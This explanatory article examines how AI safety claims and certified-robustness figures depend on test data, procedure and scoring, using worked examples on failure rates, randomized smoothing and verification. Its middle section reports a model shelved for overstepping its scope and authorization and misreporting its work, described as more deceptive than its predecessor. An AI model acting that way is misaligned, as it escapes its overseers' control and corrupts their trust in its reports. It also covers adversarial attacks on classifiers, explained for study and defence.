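# Safety claims about AI that hold only for the data they were tested on

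## What does a safety claim depend on besides the system it describes?

Companies that build AI systems test them before release for behaviour that could hurt someone, and publish some of the results. Such behaviour includes a vision system misreading a road sign after a few pixels change, a chatbot explaining how to make a poison, and a software agent deleting files it wasn't asked to touch. A safety claim is a statement, based on these tests, that a system does not behave in some harmful way or rarely does. Executives use these claims to decide whether to release a system, and regulators have begun to treat the tests behind them as their main evidence.

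Three kinds of claim are common. A developer might write them like this:

- "Our image classifier is certified robust."
- "The model responded safely to 99% of the prompts in our test suite."
- "Our red team attacked the system for weeks and found no serious failure."

All three claims are true only of particular inputs, although they are worded as descriptions of a system, like "this bridge carries 40 tonnes". The certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier's output cannot change within some distance of one given image (the certified radius). A reader of the first claim cannot tell which images the developer tried or for how many of them the proof succeeded. The 99% is a pass rate, the share of test items on which a judge found the behaviour acceptable. It depends on which prompts somebody picked and how somebody defined "safely", and the reader learns neither. The red team is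 a group of people or programs whose job is to make the system misbehave. The reader does not learn which attacks it tried or how bad a failure had to be to count as serious.

A safety claim also depends on its *reference data*, the inputs or attacks that a developer checks the claim against. If the developer changes this data, the content of the claim changes, even if the system stays the same.

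### Data, procedure and scoring

A measured failure rate depends on the system, the reference data, the test procedure and the scoring rule. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of the model. Kaur also lists the threat model (who the attacker is assumed to be, and with what means) and the tester's sampling method as separate items. A tester who changes any of these items other than the system gets a different failure rate for the same system.

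The testing procedure can greatly change the measured failure rate, even when the system, the prompt and the judge's standard stay the same. Chatbots answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Suppose a system gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 1% of the time, and a tester counts the prompt as failed if any answer is harmful. If the tries are independent, the tester has a 1% chance of seeing a failure with one try, a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) with five, and a 63% chance with a hundred.

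The scoring rule can change the measured rate of harm just as much. Imagine 1,000 responses to dangerous questions, of which 3 contain full working instructions and another 20 contain hints that a determined person could use. A judge who counts only the full instructions reports 0.3%, and one who also counts the hints reports 2.3%. Kaur likewise observes that strict judges raise the measured rate by flagging borderline answers, because the scoring rule defines what the tester counts.

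Two developers might publish attack success rates (the share of attempted attacks that produced the unwanted behaviour) of 5% and 30% after using different attacks, different numbers of tries and different judges. Those figures would not be enough to show that the first system is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova and colleagues, 2026) examines when such comparisons are valid and, according to Kaur, concludes that the conditions are rarely met.

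The meaning of a reported failure rate depends on its *estimand*, the statistical term for the quantity it is supposed to estimate. "The failure rate" is not yet an estimand, because it does not specify the unit being counted or the population of requests. Kaur's example is the release document for Claude 2, an older chatbot from the developer Anthropic. Anthropic ran 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four in 328 is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and users receive responses rather than prompts. Kaur points out that the rate per response cannot be calculated from what Anthropic published. If a single bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate could be as low as 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) or nearly as high as 20 in 1,640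 (1.2%). The reported result therefore measures how many prompts were flagged, not how often a user would have seen a harmful answer.

For most release decisions, the population of interest is the *deployment distribution*, meaning the mix of inputs a system receives in actual use, including misuse and attacks. Reference data seldom have the same mix, and testers often do not want them to.

### One system, three failure rates

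The arithmetic behind this is short. Sort the possible inputs into types. The failure rate on any mix of them is the sum, over the types, of the share of that type in the mix times the failure rate on that type:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

The f's are the failure rates on each type, and the w's are the shares, which add up to one. If the types, the procedure and the scoring rule are fixed, the f's describe the system and the w's describe the data. R combines the f's and the w's, so a reader can't work out either set from R alone.

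A hypothetical chatbot gets three types of request. Ordinary requests are about recipes and spreadsheets. Sensitive requests touch on subjects like drug doses, but come from people who mean no harm. Hostile requests come from people trying to make the chatbot misbehave. The chatbot fails on 0.01% of ordinary requests, 1% of sensitive requests and 20% of hostile requests.

| Type of request | Failure rate on this type | Share of real traffic | Share of a sensitive-only suite | Share of a half-sensitive, half-hostile suite |
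|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Sensitive | 1% | 0.9% | 100% | 50% |
| Hostile | 20% | 0.1% | 0% | 50% |
| **Failure rate on the whole mix** | | **about 0.04%** | **1%** | **10.5%** |

All three figures in the bottom row are correct, and a developer could truthfully report any of them as the failure rate, even though the largest is about 270 times the smallest.

With the traffic shares in the table, a million requests include 990,000 ordinary ones that produce 99 failures, 9,000 sensitive ones that produce 90, and 1,000 hostile ones that produce 200. Hostile requests are only 0.1% of the traffic but cause more than half of the 389 failures, so the overall failure rate is very sensitive to their share, which is hard to measure. If the product attracts attackers and hostile requests rise to 1% of traffic, replacing ordinary ones, failures per million rise to 2,188,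 more than five times as many, even though the chatbot has not changed.

The mix of requests can also reverse a comparison between two chatbots. Suppose a second chatbot fails on 0.05% of ordinary requests, 0.5% of sensitive ones and 5% of hostile ones. It does much better than the first on both test suites, failing on 0.5% of the sensitive suite, compared with 1%, and on 2.75% of the mixed suite, compared with 10.5%. On the original traffic it does worse, with 590 failures per million requests compared with 389, because it fails more often on the ordinary requests that make up nearly all of that traffic. The formula does not determine which chatbot a buyer should prefer, since R counts all failures equally. About four hundred more botched recipes and spreadsheets per million requests may be worth accepting in exchange for fewer successes by people seeking a poison.

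The hostile suite is still a useful test, because loading a suite with hard cases is an efficient way to measure how the system handles them. A tester who drew 1,000 requests at random from this traffic would expect to find one hostile request, and would learn almost nothing about the 20%. But it would be a mistake to read the suite's result as a rate for ordinary use, or to read a low rate in ordinary use as evidence about attacks.

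The example is also simplified. Hostile requests include both crude insults and patient, skilled attacks, and the 20% is an average over whichever ones the tester happened to have. So even if a developer publishes a separate rate for each type of request, each rate still depends on the mix of requests tested within that type.

Decisions about whether to release a model can depend on results like these. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Kanchwala (2026), in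 *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on each of those behaviours.

Jain's remark about laziness shows how much the result depended on the choice of tests. Evaluations made up only of tasks on which the older model tended to slack off would have shown an improvement. OpenAI had reason to give the other two a lot of weight, because it had designed the model to carry out complex tasks without human help, and a model that works alone has more chances to overstep and more to report afterwards. That reason depends on which tasks the model will be given in deployment, which can't be inferred from the test scores alone.

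Test results can also lead a developer to attach conditions to a release without stopping it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, so OpenAI required stronger safeguards for that release. By OpenAI's definition, a model at that level can, with suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction.

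### Sampling error is a separate problem

Testing on more data of the same kind does not solve this problem, because it is not caused by small samples.

Sampling error is the chance difference between the rate a test measures and the true rate for the kind of request being sampled. If a tester picks 1,000 sensitive requests at random, the measured failure rate for the chatbot in the table will usually fall within about 0.6 percentage points of the true 1%. With 100,000 requests, the margin shrinks to about 0.06 points. Adding more sensitive requests brings the result closer to 1%, the rate for sensitive requests, and not to the 0.04% that holds for the traffic. For someone who wanted the traffic figure, the larger test is worse in one respect, because the narrower margin makes the wrong number look more trustworthy.

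Adding prompts to a safety test reduces the uncertainty in its result more slowly when the prompts resemble one another. Test writers often produce a group of prompts from one template, and a system that refuses one of them will tend to refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 prompts to a group and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a suite of 520 prompts carries about as much information as 153 independent ones.

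Questions similar to those in a test are an intermediate case between the test items themselves and the requests in the world. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often both call "accuracy". *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators can compute both from the same results, and the two estimates may be close, but an estimate of generalized accuracy needs a wider uncertainty interval because another draw of questions from the same population might have been harder or easier. The choice between them can change a conclusion because, as NIST notes, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

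Both quantities, however, cover only data similar to the test data. The wider population consists of questions *like those in the benchmark*, and results on a benchmark of attacks generalize, at best, to more attacks of the same sort. Applying the results to the deployment distribution requires a linking assumption, which is a stated reason why they should carry over.

Benchmark prompts can differ considerably from real traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used public collections of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real queries from a large archive of chatbot conversations. Measured by shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave similar averages, 0.19 and 0.055.

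That is decent evidence that neither collection represents ordinary use, as expected, since both were built to gather attacks. It doesn't show whether the collections resemble the attacks that deployed systems actually receive, and Kaur doesn't claim that it does. Settling that would take a large public collection of real hostile traffic, and Kaur knows of none. In terms of the table, outsiders can measure how a system handles hostile requests they invent themselves, but they have much less evidence about what real attackers send or what share of the traffic those attacks make up.

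## What does a certified robustness radius guarantee, and for which inputs?

Attackers can often make an image classifier mislabel a photo it had labeled correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered photo is called an *adversarial example*. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the classic case, a photo of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after someone adds faint noise. Attacks also work on physical objects. For example, researchers have designed patches that make a vehicle's vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

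Developers first tried to train classifiers to resist known attacks, but other researchers broke many of these defences with stronger attacks. Even if a classifier survived every known attack, its developer couldn't tell whether an unknown one would work. Certification replaces the search for attacks with a proof. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a test checks one input, while formal verification proves that a network behaves correctly on every input in a specified region.

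The region is usually a ball around one input. A classifier F is *locally robust* at an input x, with radius ε, if for every input x′

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

The bars stand for distance, which below is usually the L2 distance. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who may move an image by a distance of 1.0 can turn one pixel from black to white, change 100 pixels by about 25 of the 255 brightness levels each, or change 1,000 pixels by about 8 levels each.

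The definition applies to a single input x and requires only that the label stay the same. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from two stricter meanings of "robust" that are also in use, neither of which a plain certificate covers. One requires every altered input to get the original's correct label, and the other requires every altered input to get whatever label is correct for the altered input itself.

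### Randomized smoothing

Computing a network's exact radius is usually infeasible, so researchers look for a radius that they can prove is safe, even if the true one is larger. *Randomized smoothing* made this practical for large image classifiers. It turns any "base" classifier into a "smoothed" one, which labels an image by a vote over many noisy copies of it. Others had proposed the method earlier with looser guarantees, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the version described here.

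To certify one image, a developer does the following:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. Run the base classifier on them and note the most common class.
2. Make another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many of them get that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the true probability that a noisy copy gets the class. Cohen and colleagues used 99.9% confidence.
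4. If p is above one half, report the class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 0.52 for p = 0.70 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99.

With σ = 0.5, if about 99,100 of the 100,000 noisy copies of one image get the same class, the lower bound p is about 0.99 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If about 70,450 copies of a second image agree, p is about 0.70 and the radius is about 0.26. If the change is spread evenly over 1,000 pixels, the first radius allows each pixel to change by about 9 brightness levels, and the second by about 2. The radii differ even though the classifier and the noise are the same, so each radius applies only to that classifier on that image.

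The proof rests on how much two clouds of noise overlap. When an attacker shifts the image by some δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely coincide, and a class that won 99% of the old cloud can't lose most of the new one. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, which is a base classifier whose errors all lie on the side towards which the attacker is moving, behind a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, the class's share of the vote after the shift is

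Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ, the inverse of Φ⁻¹, turns a point on the bell curve back into the share below it. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, a shift of length 1 leaves Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%, so the class still wins. The share falls to one half at a shift of 1.16, which is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the worst-case classifier really would change its label just beyond it. An actual network may hold out further.

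The guarantee has conditions that are easy to omit when announcing it. It applies to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who certifies that but ships the base network, to avoid the extra computation of voting, has no certificate for the shipped system. The guarantee is also statistical. With the settings above, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. And an attacker who stays inside the radius may still be able to make the vote so close that the deployed system, which estimates the vote from a limited number of copies, declines to answer.

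The radius also has a maximum. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is slightly below 1, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Adding more noise raises this maximum but makes objects harder for the base classifier to recognise.

Handling the votes differently can also change the radius for the same image. Suppose the top class has a 45% share and the runner-up has 10%, with the rest scattered over hundreds of classes. The procedure above abstains, since 45% is below one half. A formula that uses both shares, (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), gives a radius of about 0.29 at σ = 0.5, before any allowance for sampling error. That allowance is hard to keep small because the developer must now bound the probabilities of many classes at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reduce it by grouping unlikely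 classes together. They also report that two earlier papers divided the permitted error in a way that doesn't guarantee the stated confidence.

### Following the whole region through the network

*Bound propagation* uses the whole set of permitted inputs instead of random samples. It computes, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit in the network could take. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no permitted change can alter the label.

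*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) includes a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes a + b and the other a − b, and each replaces any negative result with zero. Units that do this are called *ReLUs* and are the most common kind in such networks. The output is the sum of the two units' results. The first unit ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so the output must lie between 0 and 3.

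The range of 0 to 3 contains every possible output, but the real maximum is 2. The first unit reaches 2 only when a and b are both 1, and the second reaches 1 only when a is 1 and b is 0, so they can't peak together. Simple ranges don't record this dependence. If safety required the output to stay below 2.5, the method would fail to certify this network even though it is safe. Athavale and colleagues use a more refined description of the possible values and get the same range of 0 to 3 on this example. Errors of this kind don't lead the method to certify an unsafe network, but they build up over many layers.

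A method that never certifies falsely but sometimes fails to certify a robust input is *sound but incomplete*. Complete methods settle every case, typically by splitting the problem at units that could be on or off and checking each piece separately. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, and the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) still describes a trade-off between completeness and scale, and tests its faster verifier on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photos in ten classes).

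Checking the program that actually runs is even harder, because computers round numbers, while many proofs treat a network as exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on neural-network code, including the rounding. The verifiers did best on individual components such as single layers, and solved less than 10% of the problems on whole networks.

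Smoothing avoids these scaling limits because it treats the network as a black box, so it works with almost any architecture. But it is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a single graphics card to certify one full-size photo.

### From one image to a percentage

Developers rarely publish a list of radii. The usual headline is *certified accuracy*, the share of a test set that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius or more. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) writes it, in slightly different notation, as

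CA(r) = (1/|S|) · Σ 1[g(x) = y and R(x) ≥ r],

where the sum runs over the inputs x in the evaluation set S, g(x) is the smoothed classifier's label, y is the right one, R(x) is the certified radius, and the bracket counts 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The *average certified radius*, another common headline, is the mean of R(x) over the test set, with mislabelled inputs counting as zero.

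Cohen and colleagues reported these figures for ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 categories. For each radius, they chose the noise level that gave the best certified accuracy.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

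The four rows describe three classifiers, because the middle two rows share a noise level. A buyer told only that "the ImageNet classifier is certified robust" could be getting any of the three.

The certified accuracies come from 500 test images. A score of 49% means that about 245 of them each have their own certificate. On the other 255 or so, the classifier was wrong, abstained, or had a radius below 0.5. A 501st image has no certificate. It may closely resemble the 245, and there may be good reason to expect it to be robust, but that expectation is a statistical inference. It needs an assumption linking the new image to the tested ones, which the theorem doesn't supply.

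A developer can, however, certify the 501st image when it arrives. Mangal and colleagues distinguish *post-training certification*, which measures certified accuracy on held-out data before release, from *inference-time certification*, which checks every input in use, so that a system can reject any input it can't certify or pass it to a person. Inference-time certification makes the guarantee independent of the test set, but at 110 seconds per image it is too slow for most products. Cohen and colleagues got a prediction in 0.15 seconds by using only 100 noisy copies, but it came without a radius, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. The computation needed to run the network on so many copies is one motive for *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which gives up the certificate for each input and instead limits how often certification fails across test inputs.

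### What the certificate leaves out

A system that certifies an arriving image centres the ball on the image it received, which an attacker may already have altered. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people read too much into certificates partly for this reason. Researchers usually present the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but it is strictly a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently. The two descriptions are compatible if the model's label for the received image is correct. Researchers can check this on a test set because somebody has labelled the images, but images that arrive in use have no such labels to check against.

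Suppose an attacker moves a photo of a stop sign by a distance of 1.0, and the classifier now answers "speed limit". If the lower bound on that answer's share of the vote is 70%, the procedure above will certify it with a radius of 0.26. The certificate is valid, and it guarantees that no further change smaller than 0.26 will alter the wrong answer.

Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and votes for the same class 75% of the time. At σ = 0.5, every possible image gets a certified radius of about 0.34, even though the classifier is useless. Certified accuracy partly guards against this by counting only correct answers, but the classifier would still score 90% at that radius if 90% of the test images belonged to the favoured class. A certificate for a single new image includes no check that the answer is correct.

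What a certificate guarantees also depends on how it measures distance. A full-size ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Changing each value by one brightness level out of 255 is invisible, yet it moves the image by an L2 distance of about 1.5, three times the radius in the first row of the table. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore doesn't rule out an attack that spreads tiny changes over the whole image. Cullen and colleagues give the general conversion between distance measures and note that small rotations and shifts of an image usually fall outside such certificates too. The certificates also don't cover other kinds of attack, such as planting a hidden trigger in the model during training.

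The intrusion-detection paper certifies its classifier, which detects attacks in network traffic, at L2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15. The attack it considers can change each feature of the traffic by up to 0.05, which may add up to an L2 distance between 0.19 and 0.26. The paper acknowledges that the certificates don't fully cover this attack. They also apply only to changes in features that an attacker controls directly.

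Even a radius in the right units is hard to interpret on its own. Cullen and colleagues observe that, depending on the dataset, the region within a distance of 2 from an input might contain no other natural inputs or all of them. They add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where adversarial examples can't be, which makes them easier to find, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. Overall, they worry about "security theater", in which a company hears "guaranteed" and decides it needs no other protection. This last concern is a prediction about how people will behave, and they call for studies of how users understand these guarantees.

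### The case for certifying anyway

Mangal and colleagues hold that local certification has practical value, and their best argument is that it covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Testing a classifier with known attacks gives only an upper limit on its accuracy under attack, because a better attack may lower the figure later. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, so if a classifier scores 49% at radius 0.5, no attack within that distance can bring its accuracy on those test images below 49%, apart from the small statistical error in the certificates. They prove a similar result for the population from which the test images came, provided that images of different classes lie at least twice the radius apart.

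A certified radius can also protect against images that were altered before they reached the classifier. Suppose a system answers only when it can certify a radius of ε, and attackers can't move an image further than ε. The clean original then lies within ε of the image that arrived, so the classifier gives both the same label. This holds even though the system can't tell whether an attack took place.

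The certified "speed limit" sign is consistent with this, because that attacker moved the image by 1.0 and the certificate reached only 0.26. Whenever a successful attack ends in a certified image, the attacker must have moved the image further than its certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept this mathematics and say that no attacker who stays within the radius can change the label, though the label may be wrong if the classifier had also mislabelled the original.

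Researchers still disagree about whether real attackers are limited in this way. Mangal and colleagues treat resistance to small pixel changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They argue that nobody can write a formula for "looks the same to a person", so proofs have to use distances that people can define. Researchers have since extended the same techniques to rotations by bounding the angle. Cullen and colleagues reply, in effect, that an attacker needs only one route that the certificate doesn't cover.

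On the evidence in these two papers, the value of a certificate depends on whether something outside the classifier limits the attacker. An attacker who must keep a digital image looking untouched is limited in roughly the right way, although the invisible one-level change above shows that the certified radii may be too small even for that. Nothing similar limits an attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that differs from the original by 100 brightness levels is a change of about 34 in L2 distance, more than ten times the largest radius in the table. Mangal and colleagues concede that certified defences are not widely used and that companies deploy uncertified models anyway.

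### Can a guarantee cover every input?

No useful classifier can be robust at every input, in the sense of giving the same label to any two inputs within ε of each other. If a picture of a cat is changed into a picture of a dog in steps smaller than ε, the label has to switch at some step. The pictures just before and after that step are within ε of each other but have different labels.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, solve this by letting the classifier abstain. Their definition of *global robustness* requires that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label, unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. The classifier must therefore abstain on a strip at least ε wide between any two classes, so a change of at most ε cannot turn an input labelled "cat" into one labelled "dog".

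A classifier can certify its answers with *Lipschitz bounds*, which limit how fast each class's score can change. If a class's score has bound K, moving the input by a distance d changes that score by at most K·d. Suppose an image scores 7 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", and K is 5 for both. A change of size 0.2 can move each score by at most 1, so cat still leads by 6 to 5 in the worst case, and a classifier built to withstand changes of that size answers "cat". A change of size 0.4 can move each score by up to 2, which could put dog ahead by 6 to 5, so a classifier built to withstand changes of that size abstains.

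If the classifier answers only where this check succeeds for a radius of ε/2, it is globally robust for ε. When two inputs are at most ε apart and both get answers, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each. That point must have the same label as both inputs, so their labels agree. This proof doesn't depend on a test set, so it applies to any input, including random static.

Developers still need a test set to judge whether such a classifier is useful, because even one that always abstains is globally robust. Leino and colleagues reported that, at a radius of 1.58 on MNIST, their network was both correct and certified on 63% of inputs, but that figure is for handwritten digits from one collection. On blurrier digits or another country's handwriting, the guarantee would still hold, but the classifier might abstain most of the time. An attacker can also cause abstentions deliberately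 to make the system useless.

In Lipschitz certification, the developer computes the bound K once for the whole network, and certifying each input then takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction. The hard part is getting K small enough. Computing the smallest valid K is NP-hard, as Delattre and colleagues note, and the standard substitute multiplies together a bound for each layer, which also multiplies any slack in those bounds. On ordinary networks the result is far too large to certify anything, so Leino and colleagues train theirs to keep it small. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that standard attention layers, the main component of today's language models, have no Lipschitz bound.

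Another option is to leave the network unchanged and try to verify a global property afterwards. Athavale and colleagues use the network's confidence in place of abstention. Their definition requires two nearby inputs to get the same answer if the network's confidence in both answers is above some threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it is acceptable for a picture to go from "dog" at 95% to "cat" at 60% after a small change, because a sensible user would discard the second answer. Under a stricter version, the answers must match if either one is above the threshold, so this pair is a violation.

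To check local robustness, a verifier fixes one input and varies a second within a small ball around it. Verifying global robustness scales badly because both inputs vary over the whole domain, and the verifier has to track two runs of the network together with the difference between them. Earlier tools handled networks with at most 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues reached 300 to 500, which is still tiny by the standards of modern AI.

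In their tests on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, verification took much longer when it had to cover less confident answers. For changes of up to 0.001 in each input, the verifier proved the stricter property in about three minutes for answers with confidence above 99%. It needed nearly two hours for answers above 70%, and at 60% it hit the two-hour time limit. "Global" here meant a chosen box of flight conditions, not every possible input.

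Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, attempted 817 verification problems on larger networks, with about 300 to 9,500 units. They ran an existing verifier first, then their own method on the problems it left unsolved. Together the two solved 319 problems, or 39%, within time limits of 7 minutes to 2 hours. They solved 47% of the collision avoidance problems and 21% of the CIFAR-10 problems.

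The "global" results for those image problems cover only small regions around particular images. A verifier can't search the space of all images, so Fukuda and colleagues took a seed image from a dataset and compared pairs of inputs in a small box around it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no pixel in the box differed from the seed by more than 12/256 of the brightness range. A proof for one box doesn't extend to the box around another image, so the result depends on the choice of seeds, just as a local certificate depends on the choice of x.

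Li and colleagues, who separated the three meanings of "robust", estimate the probability that a randomly drawn input has a nearby input that breaks the robustness requirement. They call this a measure of global robustness. Drawing inputs uniformly from all possible arrays of pixels would produce meaningless images, so they use a program that has learned from examples to generate new members of each class. The estimate therefore applies to the images that this program tends to generate.

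## How much does certified robustness change when the test data change?

Any robustness figure for a whole classifier summarises certificates for many individual images, so it depends on which images the developer certified. The two common summaries are certified accuracy at a chosen radius and the average certified radius. The average is more convenient because the developer doesn't have to choose a radius to report.

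### A constant classifier can win

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using this metric. They prove that a classifier that ignores its input can score arbitrarily high with enough noisy copies of each image.

Their example uses a test set with two equally common classes, A and B, and noise of σ = 1. One classifier labels every image "A". The other correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The second is more useful, since the first gets half the images wrong. But with 50 noisy copies per image, the constant classifier has the higher average certified radius, 0.565 compared with 0.544.

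The constant classifier wins because its votes are always unanimous, which earns it the largest radius that the number of copies can support. With N copies and a permitted error probability α, that maximum is σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), or 1.13 for 50 copies and α = 0.001. It gets 1.13 on every A and zero on every B, so its average is

(share of A in the test set) × (maximum radius).

This score depends heavily on the test data. The constant classifier's average rises to about 1.02 if 90% of the test images are As and falls to about 0.11 if 10% are. The useful classifier's average stays at 0.544 whatever the mix. With 50 copies, the constant classifier therefore scores higher whenever As make up more than about 48% of the test set.

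| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier, 50% As | Constant classifier, 90% As | Useful classifier, any mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 1.02 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 1.35 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 1.64 | 0.909 |

The first and third columns of scores are from Sun and colleagues, and the 90% column follows from the formula. On balanced data, the two classifiers swap ranks twice as the number of copies grows, although neither has changed. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher. At the usual 100,000 copies, its maximum radius is about 3.8, while the useful classifier gets about 1.27, so the constant one scores higher once As make up a third of the data.

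Certified accuracy handles this example better. At any radius that both classifiers can certify, the useful one scores 100% and the constant one scores 50%. But the constant classifier's score rises with the share of test data in the class it always predicts. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses certified accuracy to keep a classifier that always predicts the majority class from scoring well, but this fails when nearly all the test traffic is harmless.

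### Giving up on hard images

Nobody would deploy a constant classifier, but the average also favours a less obvious fault, neglecting hard images, because the radius grows very steeply as the vote approaches unanimity. At σ = 1, raising the correct class's share of the vote from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to the radius, as much as an image gains by going from 0% to 76%. An image that goes from 10% to 40% gains nothing, because its radius is zero in both cases. A developer can therefore raise the average more by working on images that the classifier already handles well.

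Sun and colleagues found that newer training methods produced more images with a vote share near 100%, but also more with a share near zero, than the basic method, which simply trains the network on noisy images. The method in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) makes this trade deliberately by requiring less robustness on images that the network finds hard. Sun and colleagues measured that an easy image had 0.45 times the effect of a hard one on the network's parameters during training under the basic method, and 4.28 times the effect under the method of Jeong and colleagues.

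Sun and colleagues then tried to match years of progress by explicitly favouring easy images. They dropped training images on which the network did badly, showed it the easiest ones more often, and searched for noise that still fooled it. On CIFAR-10, this gave the highest average radius of any method they compared. The table shows their results at σ = 0.5.

| | Basic noise training | Training that favours easy images |
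|---|---|---|
| Average certified radius | 0.562 | 0.760 |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0 | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| At radius 0.25 | 57.6% | 54.8% |
| At radius 0.5 | 45.7% | 49.6% |
| At radius 1.0 | 23.7% | 38.9% |
| At radius 1.5 | 9.4% | 29.0% |

The average rose by 35%, but the classifier misclassified about nine more images in every hundred when nobody was attacking it. The large losses in accuracy appeared in the versions that included the search for difficult noise. When Sun and colleagues only dropped the hard images, accuracy at radius 0 was 68.4%, almost the same as with basic training, so dropping them was not the main cause.

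Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gains at larger radii are real. Someone who expects attacks of size 1.0 should prefer the right-hand column, and someone who expects attacks below 0.25 should prefer the left. The average hides this choice, and it also hides which inputs the model fails to protect. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high average but never learns certain difficult faces. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023) note in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* that attackers may target particular inputs, however well protected the average input is. They add that standard test sets may not resemble the data in vulnerable deployed systems.

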